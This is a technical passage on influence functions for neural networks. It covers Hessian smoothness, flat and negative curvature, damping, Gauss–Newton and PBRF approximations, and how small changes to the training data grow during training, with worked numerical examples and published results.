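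Other work shows that the effect depends on more than the size of M. *Product-Stability* (2026) finds that a large third derivative helps stability in a simpler setting, but the fourth derivative matters too. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) constructs a loss for which the correction is so strong that training diverges.

In the numerical example, ‖∇S‖ is 20, so M is at least 20. If M is exactly 20, a movement of 0.1 changes the Hessian by at most 2, which is 1% of the sharpness but 200 times an eigenvalue of 0.01. The inverse Hessian depends mostly on the small eigenvalues, so it can be unstable even when the sharpness is stable.

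Some evidence suggests that curvature changes less than this in the flatter directions. Damian and colleagues assumed that the third derivative is much smaller between directions perpendicular to u, and their measurements supported this. But even 1% of the change in the example would be 0.02, which is twice the eigenvalue.

### Very wide networks

Local smoothness is a good assumption for very wide networks trained near their starting point. Take a network with one input, fixed at 1, and m hidden neurons:

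f(θ) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ).

Suppose every vⱼ starts at 1 or −1 and φ is tanh, whose first two derivatives never exceed 1 in size. A second derivative of f is nonzero only if both weights belong to the same neuron. The Hessian of the output therefore splits into m separate two-by-two blocks, and its norm is that of the largest block. Within a distance R of the starting point, no vⱼ exceeds 1 + R in size, so

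‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ (2 + R)/√m.

The gradient of f does not shrink in this way, because its squared length is a sum of m terms of order 1/m, so the parameters need to move only a distance of order 1 to change the output by a useful amount. Over a distance of 1, the gradient changes by at most 3/√m, which is 0.3 for 100 neurons and 0.03 for 10,000. The network is then almost linear in θ.

With a squared loss, M also shrinks as 1/√m while the largest curvature stays about the same. The Newton step therefore becomes nearly exact, if damping or an L2 penalty keeps the smallest eigenvalue from shrinking. But reducing M tenfold takes 100 times as many neurons, and offsetting a factor of 1/μ³ with μ = 0.01 would take 10¹² times as many.

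Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. Each neuron's weights move by only about 1/√m, so the features that the hidden layer computes hardly change. Training does change the features if we divide the output by m instead of √m. The output's gradient is then of order 1/√m and its Hessian of order 1/m, but the parameters have to move a distance of order √m. The gradient can therefore change by about 1/√m, which is as large as the gradient itself, so adding neurons no longer makes the network more linear.

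Ordinary networks are often far from the tangent kernel regime. In that regime, the Hessian would barely change and sharpness would stay almost constant, but in the VGG experiment sharpness rose about 350-fold. Cohen and colleagues found, however, that wider networks sharpened less, including under standard weight scaling.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and usually moves the parameters a fairly short distance. If the Hessian is nearly constant over a region containing the whole run, it is also nearly constant between the models trained with and without one example.

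Ju and colleagues cap how far each layer can move from its pretrained weights by projecting it back after every step. This defines a region in which to look for local constants, but it does not show that M is small there. Their measure of generalization multiplies the Hessian by the displacement on both sides, and it tracked the gap between training and test performance across seven fine-tuning methods. Curvature at the fine-tuned model is therefore informative about small weight changes, but the test did not involve removing training examples.

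Fine-tuning does not always keep a model close to its pretrained weights. Kalra and colleagues measured how large a fine-tuning step OLMo-2 7B could take before its loss on the pretraining data rose. When the new data was mostly mathematics, the curvature of the pretraining loss along the update was about ten times as high as for the other tasks they measured. Mixing in pretraining data lowered this curvature. The best results on a mathematics benchmark usually came from learning rates above the step-size limit, while a general knowledge benchmark did better below it. The settings that teach a model the most may therefore also move it furthest from where it started. However, a perfectly quadratic loss also has such a limit, so exceeding it does not show that the Hessian changed.

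*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that models pretrained toward flatter minima forget less for a given amount of learning and better tolerate rounding and random noise in their weights. Lower sharpness limits how much the loss changes when the weights move slightly, but it does not limit M.

More direct evidence comes from *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024), which studied networks trained on a series of tasks. It compared the loss with its quadratic approximation as the parameters moved away from each minimum along the sharpest directions. The approximation was reasonably accurate over a large neighborhood, but the experiment did not test flat directions, where influence steps are longest.

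### Training only the last layer

The strongest case for local smoothness is a network with every layer frozen except the last. The frozen layers turn each input into a fixed vector z, so training the last layer with logistic loss is ordinary logistic regression on z. The global constants given earlier for that loss (0.25 for β and 0.096 for M) apply if every z has length at most 1, which is easy to check.

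The constants can be smaller near the solution. *Glocal Smoothness* (Fox, Mishkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the model gives every correct label a probability above 99%, the bound on β falls about 25-fold. This alone does not improve the Newton-step bound, because the same confidence also lowers μ.

The third derivative of logistic loss is never larger in size than its second derivative. Moving the last layer's weights by a distance r therefore changes each example's curvature by at most a factor of e^r, provided the layer's input z has length at most 1. The same limit applies to the whole Hessian in every direction, however flat, and still holds with an L2 penalty.

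For r = 0.1, the curvature in any direction changes by at most about 10.5%. Integrating this change along a Newton step of that length bounds the remaining gradient at about 5% of the original, when we divide each component by the square root of the curvature in its direction. The bound contains no 1/μ³, so it remains useful when some directions are nearly flat. It is consistent with the accurate Newton estimates that Rubinstein and Hopkins found for movie reviews with fixed BERT outputs.

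The result applies only to retraining the last layer. If the removed example was also used to train the frozen layers, the estimate leaves out its effect on the features.

### How far retraining moves the parameters

None of these studies compared the size of the stable region with the distance that leave-one-out retraining moves θ. The influence formula gives a rough estimate of that distance. If we remove one of 50,000 examples, and its gradient has length 1 and points in a direction of curvature μ, the predicted step is 1/(50,000μ). The table uses M = 20, as in the self-stabilization example.

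| Curvature μ | Predicted step | Largest change in curvature | Change relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 | 0.000001% |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 400% |

All these steps are much shorter than the oscillation of 0.1 in that example, over which the sharpness changed by about 1% at most, so by that standard they stay well inside the stable region. But in the last row, the curvature that determines the step could change by four times its size before the step ends.

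With these numbers, the possible change in curvature equals the curvature itself at μ = √(20/50,000) = 0.02. Removing 100 examples with identical gradients raises this value of μ to 0.2. The stable region is therefore smallest in the flat directions, where the predicted step is longest. Retraining can also move the parameters much further than the formula predicts, because small differences between two training runs can grow.

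## Flat and negative directions of the Hessian

The smoothness constant β sets an upper bound on the size of the curvature, and M sets an upper bound on how fast it changes. An influence function inverts the Hessian, so it also requires every eigenvalue to be bounded away from zero, which neither constant ensures.

Suppose every loss is quadratic, so that M = 0, and the training loss has curvature 0.001 in one direction. If we remove an example that contributes 0.0001 to the gradient in that direction, the influence function predicts a shift of 0.1, regardless of how much curvature the example contributes. If the example contributes 0.0009 of the curvature, the retained loss has curvature 0.0001 and the true shift is 1. If it contributes 0.0011, which can happen when the losses on other examples curve downward, the retained loss has curvature −0.0001 and no minimum.

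### Eigenvalues of trained networks

In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) computed the Hessian's eigenvalues for a two-layer convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. Many were zero and others were close to zero. The Hessian's rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, fell during training. So although longer training brings the gradient closer to zero, it can make the Hessian harder to invert.

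Negative eigenvalues can be large in magnitude. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 for a ResNet image classifier, where the regularization was about 0.0001. Regularization that small cannot make the eigenvalue positive. Damping would have to exceed 5, which would distort the rest of the spectrum. With λ = 5.1, the inverses for directions of curvature 0.01 and 1 fall from 100 and 1 to about 0.20 and 0.16, and the direction of curvature −5 has the largest inverse, 10.

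Negative curvature also disrupts conjugate gradients, a standard way to compute H⁻¹v from Hessian-vector products, because the method assumes that all curvature is positive. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), the solver repeatedly hit negative curvature and stopped early, and the influence scores depended strongly on whether the limit was 10, 40 or 160 iterations.

### A nearby stationary point without convexity

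Convexity is not necessary for the influence formula to describe something real. Change the weight of example j slightly, so that the loss becomes L(θ) + εℓⱼ(θ), where ε = −1/n removes the example. Theorem 1 of Schioppa and colleagues assumes that the gradient of this loss is continuously differentiable and that H has no zero eigenvalue at the trained parameters θ̂. For small enough ε, there is then exactly one point Θ(ε) near θ̂ at which the new loss has the same gradient as the old loss had at θ̂. This point moves at the rate the influence formula gives:

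dΘ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ(θ̂) at ε = 0.

If θ̂ was a stationary point, Θ(ε) is a stationary point of the new loss. If θ̂ was a local minimum, so is Θ(ε) for small ε. The proof applies the implicit function theorem to the gradient equation, so H must be invertible but need not be positive definite. The theorem also covers training that stopped early, when the gradient at θ̂ is not zero. Θ(ε) is then the point where the new loss has that same gradient.

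The theorem does not specify how small ε has to be, but M and the smallest absolute eigenvalue of H_R determine a safe size. Let θ̂ be a stationary point, and let m be the smallest absolute value among the eigenvalues of H_R, the Hessian of the retained loss R at θ̂. Within a distance r of θ̂, the Hessian changes by at most Mr, so each eigenvalue also changes by at most Mr. All the eigenvalues therefore keep their signs out to a distance of m/M.

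To find the new stationary point, start with Δ = 0 and repeatedly replace Δ with

Δ − H_R⁻¹∇R(θ̂ + Δ).

Within a distance r of θ̂, each round multiplies the distance between any two candidates by at most Mr/m, so the process converges if it stays where this is below 1. It starts with a step of at most ‖g‖/m, where g is the removed gradient, and changes in the Hessian add at most Mr²/(2m). The process therefore stays within r if

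‖g‖/m + Mr²/(2m) ≤ r.

The left side leaves the most room for g at r = m/M, which gives

‖g‖ < m²/(2M).

This is the condition in the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, a classical result on Newton's method, and it is the best possible in terms of these constants. In the earlier one-variable example with M = −1 and h = 0.1, it allows a gradient of up to 0.005 (5% of the removed example's gradient), which is exactly the value at which the minimum disappeared.

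The table uses M = 20 and 50,000 training examples, each with the same gradient of length 1.

| m | Distance m/M | Largest safe ‖g‖ | Examples we can safely remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1,250 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00025 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0000025 | one eighth of one |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.000000025 | 1/800 of one |

Halving m has the same effect on the safe removal as quadrupling M. At m = 0, the guarantee disappears. The condition is stricter than necessary when the removed gradient has only a small component along the flat directions, but checking this requires knowing which directions are flat.

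### Why retraining may end elsewhere

A stationary point can exist without attracting gradient descent. For example, if the loss along one direction is −0.005θ², the curvature is −0.01. Reweighting that adds 0.001θ to the loss moves the stationary point from θ = 0 to θ = 0.1, as the influence function predicts. But the gradient at θ = 0 is now +0.001, so gradient descent starting there moves to negative θ and keeps going.

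Flat directions cause a different problem, because the loss on the retained examples can have many minima. Suppose a linear model with two parameters fits two examples, one requiring θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and the other requiring θ₁ = 0. The solution is (0, 2). If we remove the second example, every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 is a minimum. Gradient descent stays at (0, 2) if it starts there, but ends at (1, 1) if it starts at (0, 0). The influence function predicts no change in the parameters, which is right for the first run and wrong for the second.

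Small differences between two runs can also grow during training, which Schioppa and colleagues consider the most serious limit on influence functions.

### Damping

Damping computes (H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓⱼ(θ̂). Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, show that this is the exact first-order response of a training loss with the extra term

(λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

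This term penalizes distance from the trained parameters θ̂, whereas weight decay penalizes distance from zero. The damped formula therefore estimates how the model would change if we continued training without the example while penalizing movement from θ̂.

Damping with strength λ multiplies the predicted shift in a direction of curvature a by a/(a + λ). With λ = 0.001, it keeps 99.9% of the shift at a = 1, 50% at a = 0.001 and 1% at a = 0.00001. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, as Bae and colleagues note. If the learning rate times the number of steps is 1,000, gradient descent completes nearly all of the shift at a = 1, 63% at a = 0.001 and 1% at a = 0.00001.

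Damping also enlarges the neighborhood in which the theorem applies, since m becomes at least λ if H has no negative eigenvalues. But in the case with M = 20, λ must be about 0.028 for the theorem to cover the removal of a single training example. With that much damping, the formula keeps only 3% of the shift in a direction of curvature 0.001.

Bui and colleagues use the Hessian-Lipschitz constant to choose λ. They add M‖Δ‖³/6 to the quadratic approximation of the retained loss, which makes the result an upper bound on the true loss. The step Δ that minimizes this bound is a damped Newton step with

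λ = M‖Δ‖/2,

so longer steps get more damping. In a direction of zero curvature with g = 0.00002 and M = 20, the step is about 0.0014 and λ is about 0.014.

This λ must also be large enough to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is −5 and M = 20, the step is at least 0.5 long even when we remove no data, because moving along the negative direction lowers the loss. The result then mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of further training.

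### Keeping only the leading eigenvectors

Another approach inverts H only in the directions where its eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Schioppa and colleagues recommend finding these directions with the Arnoldi iteration, which builds them from repeated Hessian-vector products. Theorem 1 then applies to the loss restricted to those directions, so the estimate is the response of a model whose parameters can move only along them.

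Retraining can also move the parameters along the discarded directions, where the full formula predicts the longest steps per unit of gradient. With a cutoff of 0.001, the method multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature 0.0011 by about 900 but drops a direction of curvature 0.0009. It also keeps directions of large negative curvature, such as −5.

The pseudoinverse discards only eigenvalues that are exactly zero. Bui and colleagues warn that it can produce enormous steps because it still inverts eigenvalues that are nearly zero.

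In theory, the pseudoinverse can nevertheless be the right choice without convexity. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, study the derivative of the final parameters with respect to a data weight, taken through every step of training. They prove that this derivative converges to the pseudoinverse estimate plus a component in the directions of zero curvature. Their assumptions include:

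- a Lipschitz Hessian and Lipschitz gradients;
- training that converges fast enough to a local minimum;
- a removed example with no gradient in the zero-curvature directions;
- nonzero eigenvalues that stay a fixed distance away from zero at all the minima.

The last assumption is weaker than strong convexity because it allows zero eigenvalues, but it still rules out a spectrum that decays gradually toward zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue informally that the derivative diverges if training converges to a saddle point, a stationary point with some negative curvature.

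In their test on a small regression dataset, the correlation between the two predictions reached about 90% late in training. The gradient of the test quantity had almost no component in the zero-curvature directions, so leaving them out made little difference. This seems likely to hold in other settings when test examples resemble the training data, since a direction that changes no training output should barely change similar test outputs.

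### Bayesian influence functions

Instead of inverting a matrix, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, measure how losses vary together across many nearby models. They sample parameters with a probability density proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²),

using gradient steps with added noise. Removing example j makes parameters with a high loss on j more likely. If the test loss is also high at those parameters, the average test loss rises. To first order, the rise equals the covariance between the two losses.

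The covariance exists even when H has zero or negative eigenvalues, but it describes the average over a distribution of models, not a single retrained model. Suppose the summed training loss is 100θ⁴, one example contributes θ to that sum, and we want to predict how θ changes when that example is removed. The Hessian is zero at the minimum, so the influence function is undefined. With γ = 0, the covariance is about 0.034, which is very close to the true change in the average of θ, but the minimum itself moves by 0.136, four times as far.

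When H is positive definite and the parameter distribution is narrow, the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence function with λ = γ/n. The remaining terms include curvature and higher derivatives that the ordinary formula omits.

Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC, a common approximation of the inverse curvature that handles each layer separately. The two predicted the results of retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier about equally well, but the Bayesian method did worse on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. The result also depends on γ, which helps define what the method estimates.

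### The Gauss–Newton matrix

The most widely used repair replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G and then adds damping. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this as standard practice. Let fₖ(θ, xᵢ) be the network's k-th output on example i, Jᵢ the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs in θ, and Aᵢ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the outputs. Then

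H = G + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ(θ, xᵢ), where G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ.

G includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but omits the curvature of the network itself, which is in the other term. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, then G has no negative eigenvalues.

G can still have many zero eigenvalues, which is why the method still needs damping. For a network with a million parameters and ten outputs, and 50,000 examples, the rank of G is at most 500,000, so at least half of its eigenvalues are zero.

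Dropping the network's curvature can change the picture completely. Take the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² and stop training at u = v = 0.5:

| Direction | Curvature in H | Curvature in G |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0.75 | 0 |

The only direction that curves upward in H is flat in G, and the only direction that curves downward in H curves upward in G. At a minimum of the loss, where uv = 1, the two matrices are equal. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the term G omits from H is also small when a network fits every training example almost perfectly or is so wide that its outputs are nearly linear in θ.

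### The question that the Gauss–Newton estimate answers

Bae and colleagues identify a training problem for which the damped Gauss–Newton formula is correct to first order. They call its solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the parameters where training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. The PBRF for removing example j minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) ℓⱼ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

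D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex loss rises above its tangent:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

For squared error, D is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs, so it does not depend on the original labels. The first term of the PBRF therefore keeps the model's predictions close to the old ones, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third limits how far the parameters move.

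Without the second term, θˢ is the minimum, even if training stopped early. The Hessian there is exactly G + λI, because the network's second derivatives are multiplied by the derivative of D with respect to the outputs, which is zero at θˢ. In the two-weight example, D is ½(uv − 0.25)², and its Hessian at (0.5, 0.5) is G. *Steering by Influence* (2026) concludes that damped Gauss–Newton influence is exact for the PBRF when the change in weight is infinitesimal.

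### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues used the PBRF to split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

1. **Warm-start gap:** the difference between retraining from the original starting point and retraining from θˢ.
2. **Proximity gap:** the effect of penalizing distance from θˢ.
3. **Non-convergence gap:** the effect of replacing the training loss with the divergence from the old predictions.
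4. **Linearization error:** the difference between the PBRF and its first-order approximation.
5. **Solver error:** the difference between that approximation and the output of an iterative solver.

They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. The scale of the outputs varies between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

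| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
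| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The first three parts dominate in every neural network. They arise because the formula and retraining compute different quantities, so a more accurate inverse would not remove them. The transformer, which trained for only ten passes through its data, had the largest non-convergence gap.

The influence estimates also matched the PBRF much better than they matched retraining. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, their correlation with the change in test loss was between 0.81 and 0.99 for the PBRF, between −0.28 and 0.51 for retraining from θˢ, and between −0.55 and 0.45 for retraining from the original starting point. With only 20 removals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to be distinguishable from chance.

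### The part that smoothness controls

M limits only the linearization error. The PBRF's objective has curvature of at least λ at θˢ, so the condition derived above applies with m = λ. The experiments mostly used λ = 0.001. With that value, M = 20 and 50,000 examples, the condition would guarantee a nearby solution only if no more than 1/800 of an example were removed. Yet the measured linearization error was about 0.001 or less in every network except the transformer.

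One reason is that a well-fitted example has little effect on the PBRF. With squared error and one output, the formula predicts that removing an example changes the network's output on it by its current error times its leverage, a number less than 1. If the network fits the example to within 0.01, the predicted change is less than 0.01. The worst-case condition does not account for this link between gradients and curvature.

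Even a poor approximation could have a small average error, because removing one example barely changes the PBRF's predictions on most of the training data. The high correlations on test loss are better evidence that the linear approximation works.

In further experiments with a network trained on handwritten digits, this error fell as the network became wider, which fits the theory that wide networks are nearly linear in θ. More damping also reduced the error but widened the proximity gap. Removing 10% to 90% of the data increased the error sharply, so the results for single examples do not carry over to large groups.

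### Is the PBRF the right standard?

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can be more useful than retraining when a model has not converged. In that case, retraining from θˢ includes the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the removed example. To test this, they continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and compared influence estimates with the difference between the two runs. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.92 on four datasets, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from θˢ. Much of the mismatch with ordinary retraining therefore came from the extra training.

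The PBRF is also useful for finding errors in the data. When Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of handwritten digits, the 20% of examples with the highest PBRF scores included more than 80% of the wrong labels. But a close match with the PBRF does not show whether a model would have learned a fact without a certain document, because that is a question about retraining from scratch.

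*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original formula. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares group influence estimates with the PBRF rather than with the results of retraining. This comparison is a fair test of the linear approximation, but it cannot detect the first three gaps.

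Hong and colleagues used retraining to compare H with G, along with three approximations that require less compute, of which K-FAC requires the least. They trained small tanh networks on 1,617 images of digits and retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data. They used no damping and ignored eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value.

H generally predicted the retraining results at least as well as G. In an eight-layer network, replacing H with G accounted for 72% of the accuracy lost in going from H to K-FAC after 10 passes through the data, 19% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. This fits Bae and colleagues' account, since the PBRF differs most from the original training problem when training is unfinished. G is therefore a safer replacement for H late in training. However, the networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues did not test other eigenvalue cutoffs,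 which could affect the comparison.

Noise can also make influence estimates agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models only slightly, while random starting weights and batch order can change an individual model much more. With only one retraining run per example, the correlation may therefore be low even if the influence function predicts the average effect well.

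## How a small change in the data grows during training

The estimates so far use derivatives at the final parameters. Leave-one-out retraining starts from the beginning, so leaving out an example changes the first step that would have used it and every step after that. The effect on the final model depends on whether later steps shrink or enlarge small differences in θ.

### The training recursion

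Suppose training uses plain gradient descent on batches of B examples. Step t, with learning rate ηₜ, is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇Lₜ(θₜ, w),

where Lₜ is the weighted average loss on batch t. Let rₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to the data weight wⱼ. It starts at zero, because the initial parameters do not depend on the data. Differentiating the step gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ − (ηₜ/B) ∇ℓⱼ(θₜ),

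where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss at θₜ. The last term is the direct effect of example j on this step, and it appears only if the batch contains that example. The other term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, which the curvature shrinks or enlarges.

If we use all the data at every step (B = n), the learning rate is small enough, and the Hessian is positive definite and no longer changes, the recursion converges to the influence formula, −(1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues run the recursion alongside training, so they don't have to store earlier steps or compute whole Hessians. But the method needs a separate vector r for each example or group whose removal effect we want to predict.

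Applying the recursion from the first step to the last gives

r_T = −(1/B) Σₜ ηₜ Pₜ ∇ℓⱼ(θₜ).

The sum covers the steps that used example j, and Pₜ is the product of the factors (I − ηₛHₛ) over all later steps s.

### The term that TracIn leaves out

TracIn takes the dot product of the gradients of a training example and a test example at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate, without using Hessians. Schioppa and colleagues show that its derivation drops the term −ηₜHₜrₜ from the recursion, which amounts to replacing every Pₜ with the identity matrix. The total parameter change is then a plain sum of the changes at each step, as if a change at one step had no effect on the gradients at later steps.

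If a quadratic training loss has curvature 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the removed example's gradient is always g, the recursion has settled at −g/n after 100 steps. The sum without Hessians is −10g/n at that point and keeps growing in magnitude. With a curvature of −1, the sum after 100 steps is again −10g/n, but the true derivative is about −13,800g/n.

The effect of a gradient also depends on when it occurs in training. Over the last 50 steps, the effect shrinks to 0.5% of its original size if the curvature is 1 and grows 117-fold if the curvature is −1. TracIn gives both cases the same weight.

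### A bound on how far two runs can drift apart

Schioppa and colleagues bound the distance between two runs that start from the same parameters and use the same batches but different data weights. Suppose the change in data weights alters the gradient by at most c, and the gradient-Lipschitz constant is at most β (A in their paper), throughout a region containing both runs. Let uₜ be the distance between the runs after t steps.

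At each step, the two gradients differ for two reasons. The weights differ, which contributes at most c, and the parameters differ, which contributes at most βuₜ. Adding up the steps gives

uₜ ≤ c Σ ηₛ + β Σ ηₛuₛ, with both sums over s < t.

The distance appears on both sides. The discrete Gronwall inequality removes it from the right. Let S be the sum of all the learning rates, and define a sequence v that starts at v₀ = cS and grows by the rule vₜ₊₁ = (1 + βηₜ)vₜ. Then

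vₜ = cS + β Σ ηₛvₛ, with the sum over s < t.

The right side is at least as large as the bound on uₜ whenever uₛ ≤ vₛ at all earlier steps. Since u₀ = 0, induction gives uₜ ≤ vₜ throughout. Each factor 1 + βηₜ is at most e^(βηₜ), so

u_T ≤ cS e^(βS).

The published bound is cS(1 + e^(2βS)). Its proof expands the product of the factors into a sum and bounds the pieces separately, which doubles the exponent. With β = 30 and S = 0.1, the exponential is about 400 in the published bound and about 20 in the tighter one.

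Even the tighter bound quickly becomes useless in ordinary training. At the edge of stability, β is about 2/η, so the bound can triple at every step, growing by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ over 100 steps. A ReLU network may have no finite β in the region.

### Why β cannot tell growth from contraction

β limits the size of the curvature but not its sign. On a quadratic loss with curvature a, each step multiplies an existing gap between two runs by 1 − ηa. The table shows the result of 100 steps with η = 0.001, so that S = 0.1.

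| Curvature | β | Existing gap multiplied by | Gap caused by a constant gradient difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −30 | 30 | 19 | 0.61 |

The first and last rows have the same β and therefore the same bound, which is 2.0 in the tighter version and 40 in the published one. But the loss with positive curvature nearly erases an existing gap, while the one with negative curvature enlarges it 19-fold. The exponential in the tighter bound is close to the actual growth under negative curvature but far too large under positive curvature.

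A lower limit on the curvature gives a better bound. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −ρ and the learning rate is at most 2/β, each step multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 + ηρ, so ρ replaces β in the exponent. For a convex loss, ρ = 0 and the gap is at most cS. If the loss is μ-strongly convex and the learning rate is at most 1/β, the gap is at most c/μ however long training lasts.

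The ResNet of Schioppa and colleagues had a Hessian eigenvalue of about −5 and a starting learning rate of 0.1. At that learning rate, a gap along the corresponding eigenvector would grow by about 50% per step as long as the curvature stayed the same.

### The BERT and ResNet experiments

Schioppa and colleagues measured the growth in two networks. They fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences by sentiment and trained a ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10. All runs were deterministic, with the same batch order and the same random numbers for dropout (which switches off random units during training), so any gap between runs came from the change in data weights, apart from possible rounding effects.

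Training was continued from an intermediate checkpoint with and without extra weight on 16 examples. The distance between the two runs grew quickly at first and then more slowly, and both phases were roughly exponential in the learning rate summed over steps. For BERT, a linear fit to the logarithm of the distance had an R² of at least 0.9 in the slower phase. The fitted growth rates ranged from 30 to 130, depending on the extra weight. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001, a growth rate of 30 would double the distance about every 2,300 steps, and a growth rate of 130 would double it about every 530.

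They conclude that the exponential bound is realistic. But they fitted the growth rate instead of measuring β, so the experiment shows exponential growth but doesn't test whether β predicts the rate. In addition, BERT was trained with Adam, while the proof covers only plain gradient descent.

In another experiment, Schioppa and colleagues tested how long influence scores remain useful. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time, and continued training. At every step, they compared the actual changes in test loss with influence scores calculated at the starting checkpoint. They repeated this nine times with different examples.

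For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and fell more slowly. Starting from a later BERT checkpoint gave the same pattern, and averaging TracIn over three checkpoints did not help. Fine-tuning BERT with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam slowed the decline.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but not the effect of retraining from scratch. They therefore suggest using the scores to correct mistakes through brief fine-tuning. One method finds the training examples that most support a wrong prediction, gives them the correct label and fine-tunes on them for up to 50 steps. On BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabeling random examples with the same wrong label.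 On the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

### When growth makes the estimate fail

A first-order estimate can stay accurate even when the gap between two training runs grows exponentially. In the quadratic example with curvature −30, the gap grows 19-fold but stays proportional to the gradient difference, so the recursion predicts it exactly. The prediction fails when the gap becomes large enough that the curvature differs between the two runs.

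The double-well loss from earlier, (θ² − 1)²/4, shows how the recursion can become inaccurate as training continues. Suppose the original run stays at θ = 0, the top of the hump, and removing an example adds −0.001 to the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the recursion predicts a shift of 0.116 after 50 steps, within 1% of the true shift. After 100 steps, it predicts 13.8, but the true shift has settled near 1.

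If the runs are a distance u apart, using the Hessian at only one of them adds an error of up to ηMu²/2 per step, where M is the Hessian-Lipschitz constant. This limit grows with the square of the gap, so a 20-fold increase in the gap raises it 400-fold. Later steps can also enlarge the error once it has been added. The removed example's own Hessian adds another error, as it did for the influence function. The guarantee on how long the prediction stays accurate therefore depends on both M and β, which limits how fast the gap can grow.

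The BERT experiment does not separate these effects. The scores came from a single checkpoint and left out the curvature at later training steps, so they could have faded even if the full recursion had remained accurate.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that follow the whole training path. They removed an example from one training step, left every other step unchanged and finished training. They compared the actual changes in loss with predictions from two recursions, one derived for plain gradient descent and one for AdamW, the optimizer they used. The table gives rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

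| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW recursion | Plain recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

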